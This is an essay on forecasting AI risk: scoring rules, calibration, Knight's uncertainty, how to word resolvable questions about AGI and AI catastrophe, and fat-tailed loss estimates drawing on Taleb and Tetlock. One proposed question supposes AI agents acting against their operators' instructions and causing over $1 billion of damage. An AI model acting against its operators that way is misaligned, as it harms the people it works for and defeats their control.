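# Which AI risk questions can be given calibrated probabilities

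## What calibration means and how it is checked

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, and from 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence community paid for tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast political events around the world. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now ask for probability forecasts too. Some of their questions resemble those in the tournaments, such as whether a model will reach a stated score on a stated test by next June. Others ask whether AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe this century. A forecaster may answer "5%" to both kinds of question, but one answer may be far more informative than the other.

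Probabilities for AI risks are subjective: they measure how confident a person is, given what that person knows. Two people can give the same event different probabilities without either making an arithmetic error. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they put at 20% will happen. Checking this requires a set of forecasts and their outcomes, and it is hard to do for AI risk largely because the outcomes are missing.

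### Ten forecasts and their scores

Suppose a forecaster, A, answers ten yes-or-no questions, giving five of the events a 20% probability and the other five 80%. The questions then resolve, meaning someone settles each as yes or no by criteria fixed in advance. One of the 20% events happened, and so did four of the 80% events.

| Stated probability | Outcome | Forecasts | Squared error of each | Log of the probability given to what happened |
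|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | did not happen | 4 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 20% | happened | 1 | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 80% | happened | 4 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 80% | did not happen | 1 | 0.64 | −1.61 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better and zero is perfect. A's score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. The log score is the average of the last column, which is −0.50 in natural logarithms, and scores closer to zero are better. It helps to check the definition before comparing published Brier scores, because some people add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses this doubled definition, though the numbers in its worked example are not doubled.

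Under both scores, forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes p but states q expects a Brier score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so stating any other number makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper, and *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists the Brier and log scores as examples.

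To check calibration, sort the forecasts by the number stated:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% |

A is perfectly calibrated on these ten questions, but ten is too few to conclude much from. If the events she puts at 20% really happened 40% of the time, there would still be about a 26% chance that exactly one of the five happened, compared with 41% if her estimate is right.

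A good forecaster also needs discrimination, which is how well they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that measure calibration and discrimination separately, a result that *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes as the first of its kind. The score equals uncertainty, minus discrimination, plus miscalibration. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in its row of the table. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that observed frequency and the overall rate, here five in ten. Uncertainty is the score of somebody who states the overall rate every time, here 0.25. Three more forecasters, answering the same ten questions, show how miscalibration and discrimination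 can vary separately.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% and 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| B | 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| C | 1% where A says 20%, 99% where A says 80% | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.196 | −0.93 |
| D | 60% for the five events that happened, 40% for the five that did not | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.51 |

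B is as well calibrated as A, but it doesn't help anyone tell one event from another. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that a constant forecast can be perfectly reliable without discriminating at all. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore uses a benchmark in which a useful forecast must score better than a constant forecast of the average rate, which requires its discrimination to outweigh its miscalibration.

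C sorts the events exactly as A does but is far too confident. C still ranks ahead of B on the Brier score, but it ranks last on the log score because it gave a probability of only 1% to two of the outcomes that occurred. If C had given them 0%, its log score would have been minus infinity, while its Brier score would have risen only to 0.20. The choice between the two scores matters a good deal for rare disasters, where the danger lies in wrongly calling something impossible.

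D was on the right side of 50% every time, but his calibration is terrible because his 60% events always happened and his 40% events never did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* cite the philosopher James Joyce for the objection that calibration is a poor measure because one set of probabilities can be better calibrated than another that is uniformly closer to the truth. B, for example, is better calibrated than D, even though D's forecasts are uniformly closer to the truth. Someone who had D's record could read his "60%" as "almost certainly" and would then beat A easily. Nobody could do anything similar with B's forecasts, because a record lets a user repair bad calibration but not add discrimination that was never there.

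### A single forecast has no calibration

A single forecast of 30% can't match its outcome, because the event either happens or doesn't. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, makes this precise with a broader definition of calibration than the row-by-row one: the probabilities stated for a given set of events should add up to the number of those events that occur. For a set of one event, the sum is the forecast itself and the count is 0 or 1, so only a forecast of 0% or 100% can meet this definition.

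Calibration is therefore a property of a forecaster or method over a set of questions, and the result can depend on the choice of set. All four forecasters above expected five events in total, and five happened, so all of them pass on the full ten questions. C and D fail only when the rows are checked separately.

In Höltgen's account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which selects features of a situation and turns them into a number. The method may be a weather model, an actuary's table or a person thinking hard. Asking whether a question about AI can be given a calibrated probability is therefore most useful if it means asking whether the question belongs to a set that can be scored, and whether it resembles the rest of that set closely enough for the score to apply to it.

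How far a score on past questions applies to new ones can partly be calculated. Höltgen proves a bound on how often a sample will mislead. If a method's average error over a whole population of questions is 0.2, at most about one in ten samples of 200 questions will show an error below 0.05, and for samples of 500 the limit falls to 0.4%. Testing small probabilities takes even more questions, since a forecaster who is right to say 1% will see only about five events in 500 questions. But the bound holds for samples drawn from the same population as the new question, and no theorem can establish that they were. An excellent record on elections is evidence of skill at forecasting elections, and whether a question about an AI takeover belongs to the same population is a judgment that people can reasonably refuse to make. Höltgen allows that good past calibration gives some reason, perhaps a small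 one, to rely on a single new forecast. He thinks it is too much to hope for calibration on a set as small as a handful of very grave decisions.

### Knight's uncertainty and the betting-odds reply

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. Each face of a die has a one in six chance by symmetry. Fire insurers count how many similar buildings have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has neither symmetry nor enough similar cases to count, so he forms an estimate, and probably also an opinion of how good it is. Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, by calculation or from statistics, and used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group can be formed because the situation is close to unique.

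Subjectivists replied that an event can have a probability even if it has never happened before. Bruno de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, tied probability to betting. If 30 cents is the price at which a person is equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if an event occurs, that person's probability for the event is 30%. He required only that a person's prices be coherent. Someone who gives 60% to an event and 60% to its not occurring fails this test, because they would pay $1.20 for two tickets that together pay exactly one dollar. Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, built a theory of decision on such personal probabilities. He complained that rival views could make no sense of the remark that France is very unlikely to become a monarchy within ten years. He considered it an ordinary probability statement.

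Unique events can have probabilities in this sense, because one can always state odds. But coherence doesn't make those odds reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that a perfectly coherent person may assign 0.999 to the proposition that the sentence he is reading rules the universe. The subjectivists knew that coherence was not enough. Savage admitted that he could determine his probability of a Democrat becoming the next president only roughly, and that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others. *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, an article on his less-read Italian writings, argues that even de Finetti granted Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty some force when different people sensibly disagree about the probability.

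Knight's urn example shows the difference between stating a probability and knowing something about the outcome. One man knows only that an urn holds red and black balls, while another knows that it holds three red balls for every black one. The first would have to bet as if the chance of drawing red were 50%, and the second would say 75%. Both odds are coherent, but the first man would say 50% for any such urn, whatever it held, which makes him like forecaster B. A probability carries information when the method behind it gives different numbers to events that turn out differently, and the only way to check this is to keep a record of forecasts and outcomes.

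Knight noted that where no group of similar events exists, one can still group a person's decisions across many situations and assess that person's judgment. He thought this worked only within narrow limits. The forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015 tried it on a large scale, with better results than his remarks would suggest. The Good Judgment Project, the winning team, collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 political events, many of them one-offs. Mellers and colleagues report that its pooled forecasts fell on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. More tellingly, when they rounded the forecasts of the top 2% of participants, the "superforecasters", to the nearest ten percentage points, accuracy got significantly worse, so the finer distinctions carried information.

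So the probability of a unique event can still be informative, provided the person who states it has a track record on similar questions. However, all 500 of those events resolved within a few years. Höltgen equates Knight's uncertainty with the absence of a trusted prediction method, which seems the most useful way to put it. Whether an AI question falls under risk or uncertainty then depends on what methods people have and how well those have performed, and the answer can change as records grow.

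### Tail, payoff and reference class

Three properties of a question largely determine how informative its probability can be. One is how fat the tail of the distribution of outcomes is. In a fat-tailed distribution, the largest cases dominate the total. War deaths are distributed this way, since one war can kill more people than dozens of others together. Heights are not, since the tallest person among a thousand adds hardly more to their combined height than anybody else does. The tail index (alpha) measures how quickly the chance of larger outcomes falls, and a lower index means a fatter tail. Averages from a fat-tailed distribution are unreliable because the case that would dominate the average may not have happened yet.

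The payoff is what the event costs or brings to the person deciding. Höltgen uses an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day costs 1 unit, being caught in the rain without it costs 3, and so it pays to carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. This payoff is simple: it is fixed once the event happens, and a probability is all the decision needs. If "rain" could mean anything from a damp coat to a flood that takes the house, the payoff is open-ended, it grows with the size of the event, and the 25% rule is worthless. The same event can be simple for one person and open-ended for another. Someone with a $100 bet on whether an AI-run cyberattack will occur this year has a simple payoff, and an insurer who has promised to cover all the damage does not. (Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes on risk, crosses tail with payoff to get a map of four kinds of decision.)

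The last property is whether a reference class exists, a set of past cases from which to take a frequency, called the base rate, for the new one. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure that Höltgen presumes came from data on women with the same gene mutation. Other doctors might have grouped her differently and given another number, and the data alone can't determine which grouping is right. For cancer, every plausible group at least contains many patients. For an event that would be the first of its kind, the classes are looser. Knight remarked that "it is always possible to form classes if the bars are let down", so finding one proves little.

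## Writing a question that an outcome can settle

A forecast can count toward a track record only if someone can later determine whether the event happened, so the first thing to check in an AI question is its wording. If two honest judges with the same evidence could reasonably disagree on the answer when the question falls due, a score based on it means little. The probability also means little, because the forecasters may have had different events in mind.

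Even professional question writers fail this check fairly often. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public events, has annulled about 8% of its questions. The paper's own system wrote 1,499 questions on matters such as court cases, hurricanes and regulation, all due within about three months, and three AI agents then settled each one. The agents disagreed on 131, partly because they read carelessly and tended to trust search snippets. But when a human forecaster checked 100 of the questions, three had no proper answer because the permitted sources lacked the data. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. A question therefore needs a source as well as a definition, and preferably a backup source. Questions about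 AI that run for decades, on things nobody yet measures, will probably fail more often.

### Vague terms and the cost of narrowing them

"Human-level AI" fails the check because people disagree about what it means. The Metaculus question *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) avoids this problem by describing an exam. Forecasters are to assume that three interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students, in physics, mathematics and computer science, from leading universities. The interviewers pick questions that favour the students. The answer is yes if the machine outscores at least two of the students before 2040.

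Two judges would rarely disagree about the result of such an exam. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from 2024, cites a forecast of 96% from more than 1,300 people. The forecast was the same in November 2025, with 2,800 forecasters. The essay accepts the number but calls the definition "so watered down that it doesn't mean much for policy". It objects that exam results are a poor guide even to whether AI will replace workers.

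The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, uses a definition much closer to what people worry about. It appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is there a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
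- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

Nobody could examine every occupation, so the forecasters predict whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate of 20% before 2040, compared with 96% for the exam. Different people made the two forecasts, but a headline about "human-level AI before 2040" could refer to either. Definitions also change easily, even in the institute's own article, where a footnote describes AGI as beating the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost.

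In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that criteria specific enough to settle a question about AGI are usually easier to meet than the broad idea behind them, so they probably make AGI look nearer than it is. The report also separates three events that "arrival" can mean: a capability first exists in a laboratory, companies put it into wide use, and the economy or the balance of power measurably changes. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

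A question writer can narrow a question so far that its answer is barely relevant to what we wanted to know. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. The question resolved as "no", from which we learn something about OpenAI's publicity but very little about GPT-5.

A question writer can fix this by naming the stage and then asking several questions, some closer to the real concern than others. A question about an exam score is easy to settle. Changes in the labour market and military spending on AI are harder to define but matter more to a government, and the 2024 essay recommends forecasting them directly. Testing the wording on forecasters first also helps. Even after extensive vetting, people read a LEAP question about AI in school classrooms in opposite ways, so LEAP dropped it from its analysis.

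### When a panel decides the answer

The institute prefers to settle LEAP's questions with published data or commissioned research, according to its working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Where no such data exist, it plans to ask the panelists to estimate the true value on the day the question falls due. It may also score some forecasters only by comparing their answers with other people's, although it had not done so in the first three rounds. The paper cites earlier research in which pooled expert estimates of this sort proved accurate in hindsight, so a panel can be a reasonable judge, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's estimate as well as the outcome itself.

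This caused an error in LEAP's first report. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then estimated what percentage of the panel would pick each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", and the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expected share of votes is different from the probability of an outcome. A pollster who expects a candidate to take 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win.

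In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal separated the questions that the report had conflated. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens and to announce it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel's verdict will be "rapid" should then be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If she has to predict the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" instead, her best answer depends on the scoring rule. In a similar example, titotal gets 35% of the panel under squared error and 20% under absolute error. Few people will do such sums during a survey, particularly when the question runs to three and a half pages. One superforecaster who took part admitted that he had misread the question.

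The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct question. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, added that asking experts to predict the panel separates a stubborn expert's own view from the view of his peers. He also noted that the report's main findings had other support. titotal replied that one number can't separate the two, because an expert who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance gives the same answer as one who thinks the panelists will choose at random. titotal suggested asking for both the direct probability, to learn what experts believe, and a prediction of the panel's verdict, to score them. That seems right, and it requires only one extra question.

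LEAP's 2026 AGI question asks for a probability, which avoids the earlier confusion over shares. But the probability is still that of a majority opinion, and the institute's headline was that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100. The institute has announced monthly surveys only through 2028, so it is unknown who would form the panel in 2090.

### Which policy the probability assumes

A single probability of AI catastrophe combines the hazard with society's response to it. Suppose two people both give an AI catastrophe this century a 5% chance. One thinks the danger is slight and would say 5% even if nobody took precautions. The other thinks there is a 50% chance of grave danger and a 90% chance that governments and companies would contain it. They would accept the same bets on the outcome, but only the second would be alarmed by a plan to scrap the precautions.

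A reader who commented on the 2024 essay used asteroids to illustrate the problem. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, governments would probably try to divert it and might well succeed. That makes extinction less likely, but it would be foolish to conclude that nobody needs to divert asteroids. A forecaster can leave human action out of an estimate of asteroid risk, or project emissions without climate policy, but AI has no such baseline. Without human action there would be no AI, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask.

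Someone choosing between two policies needs a probability of AI catastrophe under each, which doesn't require imagining a world without any safety effort. The commenter therefore went too far in concluding that such probabilities are entirely useless, but the objection does show that a question must specify the policy. Sarma and colleagues make the related complaint that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change that probability. They recommend conditional questions, in which forecasters give the probability of one event supposing that another occurs. If the condition isn't met, the question is annulled and nobody receives a score.

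Metaculus has published such a pair. Its forecasters gave a 30% chance of US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050 if the parity question resolves as yes, and 15% if it resolves as no. The gap shows that they consider the two events correlated, but not that human-machine parity would cause the restrictions, since rapid investment in computing might bring about both.

Mistaking such a gap for an effect is more dangerous when the condition is a policy. Suppose forecasters put an AI catastrophe at 8% if Congress passes a strict safety law and at 4% if it doesn't. The law might still be entirely beneficial, because Congress is more likely to pass it after a frightening accident, which is also a sign that catastrophe is closer. A question writer can reduce this problem by fixing the circumstances just before the choice, for example by asking only about the case where the bill reaches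 a final vote and the count is close. Even then, the forecasters might know something about the vote that also bears on the danger.

Conditional questions also have a practical weakness, because only one forecast in each pair can be checked against what happens. The forecasters give parity a 96% chance, so they expect the "if no" forecast to be checked only about one time in 25 and have little reason to think hard about it.

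Conditional forecasts can still help show what people disagree about. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff and other groups for economic forecasts, both unconditional and assuming rapid AI progress. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Someone who saw only the unconditional forecasts could easily have thought the main disagreement was about timing.

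### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI may affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues describe how optimistic forecasts can speed up development by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones can slow it down. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a plan for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind its competitors if it progressed more slowly than the law predicted. They also warn that people with a stake in AI companies may trade in prediction markets to influence what others believe about AI, which is easiest on questions about the distant future that few people trade on.

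Warnings tend to make the events they forecast less likely. Suppose that a certain AI accident has a 30% chance if the government does nothing and a 2% chance if it acts, and that the government acts whenever the published forecast is 10% or more. Any forecast of 10% or more then lowers the true chance to 2%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 30%, so no forecaster, however skilled, can publish the correct probability.

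Her score will also mislead people about her skill. If she publishes 30% and the government prevents the accident, her Brier score on that question is 0.09, while a rival who said 2% all along gets 0.0004. The rival looks better even though acting on his forecast would have left the danger at 30%.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing both conditional forecasts, 30% if the government doesn't act and 2% if it does. Both remain true whatever the government does, and together they give it the information it needs. But if the warning persuades the government to act, the 30% forecast can't be tested.

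### Rewriting "Will AI cause a disaster?"

This question has no deadline and no judge, and "cause" and "disaster" could mean almost anything. One Metaculus question fixes the size: if an AI catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the human population by 95% or more? Its forecasters say 30%. At that size, however, the survivors might have other priorities than scoring forecasts, and with outright extinction nobody could ever record a "yes". Three smaller questions would cover part of the worry and could resolve:

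1. Will an official accident investigator in the US, the UK or the EU publish a report before 2031 that lists an AI system among the causes of a single event in 2027–2029 that killed at least ten people?
2. In January 2030, will more than half of 40 insurance specialists, named in advance, agree that AI agents acting against their operators' instructions caused over $1 billion of damage in 2029?
3. If no US federal law in force on 1 January 2028 requires independent testing of the most capable AI models before release, will a US accident investigator report before 2031 that an AI system helped cause an event in 2028 or 2029 that killed at least ten people?

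A judge can settle the accident question just by reading the reports, because the investigators decide what counts as AI and as a cause. However, the question would miss slow or hidden harm. The insurance question covers damage that perhaps no agency is counting, but it relies on opinion, so forecasters should also directly estimate the probability that the damage will exceed $1 billion. The question about testing needs a second version that assumes such a law is in force, though the difference between the two answers would still not measure the law's effect. The thresholds of ten deaths and $1 billion are arbitrary, since disasters have no typical size, and the probability of crossing a threshold doesn't show how far beyond it the losses might go.

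## Checking whether the probability of an event says anything about its cost

Two insurers can agree that an AI accident costing more than $1 billion has a 1% chance of happening next year and still disagree fivefold about what to charge for covering it. This is because they expect different costs for accidents that pass $1 billion, which the 1% does not measure. Once a question is soundly worded, we should therefore check whether the person asking needs only the chance of the event or also its size. If the size matters, we also need to know whether past cases can supply a usable average.

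### Taleb's four kinds of decision

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) retells a story about a trader who tells his boss that the market will go up. The boss is furious when he learns that the trader has bet on a fall, but the trader's forecast and bet were consistent. Suppose the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. It will probably rise, but it loses 2.3% on average, so a bet on a fall is the better investment.

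Taleb's *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (2008) generalises the story by sorting decisions into four groups, according to whether the probability distribution has thin or fat tails and whether the payoff is simple or open-ended (which Taleb calls "complex").

| | Simple payoff | Open-ended payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | Estimates are very safe. Example: a casino bet | Estimates mostly work. Example: the total weight of an airliner's passengers |
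| Fat tail | Errors about the extremes do little harm. Example: a $100 bet on whether a war will break out | Estimates of the expected loss are dangerous. Example: insuring a region against all war damage |

The first problem in the last cell is that the largest events have the fewest records, and under a fat tail they also account for most of the loss. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, an essay for general readers, estimates that it takes about 3,000 days of records to establish the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 days or more for one that happens once in 5,000. People usually fill the gap by fitting a curve to the ordinary cases and extending it, but many curves fit those cases about equally well and give very different answers for extreme ones. Even someone who assumes the right family of curves still has to estimate the tail index. Taleb computed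 it more than 40,000 times from samples of economic data and found an average error of more than 1. A smaller error can change the expected loss above a threshold by a factor of ten. He concludes that in this cell it is better to have no model than to use just any model.

Taleb also puts a case in the fat-tailed row when he doesn't know its distribution. This is a sensible rule for a trader who wants to stay solvent, but it means an AI risk can be put in the last cell without any evidence that its tail is fat.

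Nobody can change the distribution, so Taleb recommends changing the payoff. An insurer that caps payment at $5 million per customer pays the same whether the customer loses $6 million or $600 million. Taleb adds in a footnote that many capped claims together can still produce a loss that is hard to distinguish from an uncapped one. This matters for software, where one faulty update can hit thousands of customers on the same day. The cap also leaves the rest of the loss with the customer, so it doesn't reduce the total loss to society.

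### The loss beyond the threshold

An obvious way to turn a probability into a cost is to multiply it by the threshold: 1% of $1 billion is $10 million. This is too low, because an event that passes $1 billion rarely stops there. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write out the missing part. If X is the loss, K the threshold and P(X > x) the chance that the loss exceeds x, then

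expected loss from events above K = K · P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

Every event above the threshold costs at least K dollars, which gives the first term. Each dollar beyond K adds to the expected loss in proportion to the probability that the loss reaches that amount, and the integral sums those probabilities.

With a thin tail, the integral becomes negligible beside the first term as the threshold rises. With a power law, the standard model of a fat tail, it never does. Under a power law, multiplying the size by ten always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same number, 10 to the power α, where α is the tail index. For losses above K this gives P(X > x) = P(X > K) · (K/x)^α. The integral then comes to K · P(X > K)/(α − 1), and the total is

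α/(α − 1) · K · P(X > K).

A perfect forecaster would give two hazards the same probability if each had a 1% chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage in a year, but their expected losses from such events could differ greatly. If one hazard has a tail index of 2, an event above the threshold causes $2 billion of damage on average, so the expected annual loss is $20 million. If the other has an index of 1.1, the average is $11 billion and the expected annual loss is $110 million.

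Their records would probably look alike too. Under the fatter tail, losses above $1 billion average $11 billion, but half of them are below $1.9 billion and about 93% are below the average. If one such event happens per century, it takes about a thousand years to record ten of them, and there is a 48% chance that all ten will be below the average.

When α is 1 or less, losses have no finite average. At exactly 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare, so losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add as much to the expected loss as losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and so does every further tenfold band. Below 1, each band adds more than the one before. Any real record still has an average, but it keeps jumping upwards as larger losses occur. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) therefore call variables with an α of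 1 or less "simply not forecastable", and as a rule of thumb they extend this to anything up to 2.5. By their figures, when α is about 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. These warnings apply to the size of the loss. The chance of passing a fixed threshold has a finite average however large the losses are, because it always lies between 0 and 1.

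Real losses are also limited by how much there is to destroy. The next table gives the expected loss from events above $1 billion, again with a 1% chance of such an event, if losses follow the power law up to a cap and any larger loss counts as equal to the cap.

| Tail index | No cap | Cap at $10 trillion | Cap at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 1.1 | $110 million | $70 million | $60 million |
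| 1 | infinite | $102 million | $79 million |
| 0.7 | infinite | $505 million | $241 million |

Capping the loss makes the expected loss in every row finite. With an index of 2, the choice of cap hardly affects the result. With an index of 0.7, raising the cap from $1 trillion to $10 trillion doubles the expected loss, and if nobody has ever seen an event near either limit, there is no data for choosing between them. Varying the cap is therefore an easy way to test whether an expected loss means much.

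### How fat the tails of cyber losses and epidemics are

AI accidents have no loss record long enough to fit a tail, so the nearest evidence comes from hazards that AI might make worse. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published tail indices, which are 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear power accidents, 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also reports indices below 1 for cyber losses between 2008 and 2020, largely regardless of business sector, and warns that this could make the losses uninsurable.

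*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studies cyber events that hit several organisations at once. The researchers used a language model to find more than 150 of them in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured each event by its number of victims, because claims don't show the full economic loss. Their best fit has a tail index of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. Extrapolating from this, they expect a loss of $200 billion about once in 206 years. They find this encouraging, since two natural disasters in the last 20 years cost more than that.

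They take comfort from the frequency of events of one size, but an insurer also needs to know how much events would cost. With an index of 0.74, events in each tenfold size range contribute about 1.8 times as much expected loss as those in the range below, so the losses beyond $200 billion matter more than those just short of it. The 206-year estimate is also very uncertain. When they refitted the model to resampled data, the standard deviation was 621 years. The model also predicts an event ten times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, only once in 28 years, whereas a list of historical cyber catastrophes contains nine in 28 years if MOVEit cost $1 billion. They reply that most of the losses on that list occurred before 2005 and that victim counts are only loosely related to costs.

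There are also reasons to suspect a thinner tail. A log-normal distribution, whose tail falls off faster than a power law's, fits the claims slightly better, though not significantly so. Henderson and colleagues also point out that people can limit losses by reacting. When the NotPetya malware spread, companies it hadn't reached began switching off their computers. The claims end in 2024, too early to show whether AI agents have changed the tail in either direction.

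The record for epidemics is much longer but no more conclusive. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) estimated a tail index of about 0.62 from 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. An index below 1 implies an infinite mean, which they call only apparent because no disease can kill more people than are alive. After capping deaths at the world population of 7.7 billion, they estimated that epidemics killing more than about 200,000 people kill 20.1 million on average, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

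*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) found that a log-normal, which has a finite mean even without a cap, also fitted the same 72 epidemics well. It fitted significantly better than a power law except among the 21 largest epidemics, where the data couldn't distinguish the two. The estimated tail index also kept rising as Corral raised the minimum size, as it would if the data were log-normal. The infinite mean is therefore unproven. But with Corral's parameters, the average epidemic would kill about 25 million people, five times the 4.9 million average of the actual record, and more than half of that figure comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Under either distribution, anyone who wants an expected death toll has to choose a maximum size for an epidemic.

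### Taleb against Tetlock

Forecasting tournaments mostly score yes-or-no questions, so a superforecaster's record covers the probabilities of events but not their sizes. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo made this complaint during the first months of COVID-19, in an argument with the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who wanted more reliable data before governments took drastic measures. In their paper, published in a journal in 2022, they mainly criticize forecasting pandemic deaths as a single number, but in passing they call superforecasting a "masquerade". They grant that people may be able to forecast the chance of passing a threshold, but consider such forecasts "essentially useless for risk management purposes", because an insurer has to cover the loss, not just predict that there will be one. They would rather estimate the tail directly with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest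 cases.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasting had never aimed to describe the tails of distributions. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which aimed to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon and to which experts gave probabilities between 10% and 90%. The paper uses signal detection theory, which describes the trade-off between catching real threats and raising false alarms, to separate the forecaster's job from the policymaker's. The forecaster's skill determines how good the available trade-offs are, and the policymaker chooses among them.

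| Share of real threats caught | False alarms among harmless cases, superforecasters | False alarms among harmless cases, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

These figures come from hypothetical curves that roughly match tournament results. They support the claim that forecasting skill is worth having, since it halves the false alarms for a moderately cautious government. They also suggest that a government that insists on catching 99% of threats gains very little from better forecasters, a limit the reply doesn't discuss at length.

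The more damaging part of the reply concerns the choice of threshold. Taleb and colleagues had conceded that some risk claims are frivolous and had limited their call for precaution to systemic risks that multiply, as a contagious disease does. Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone can reject a frivolous claim without judging it improbable. Anyone who dismisses a worst-case story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider is relying on a tacit probability. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent an average loss of $1 trillion if the danger is real, anyone who rejects it on cost grounds is acting as if the probability of the danger were below 0.1%. The mathematics of fat tails can justify a loss estimate above $1 trillion, but it can't establish whether the worst-case story is true.

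Tetlock and colleagues concede that they expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they say neither side knows how rare events must be before it disappears. They also accept that describing tails would require different questions, which ask forecasters for a whole distribution of outcomes, and a scoring rule such as the log score.

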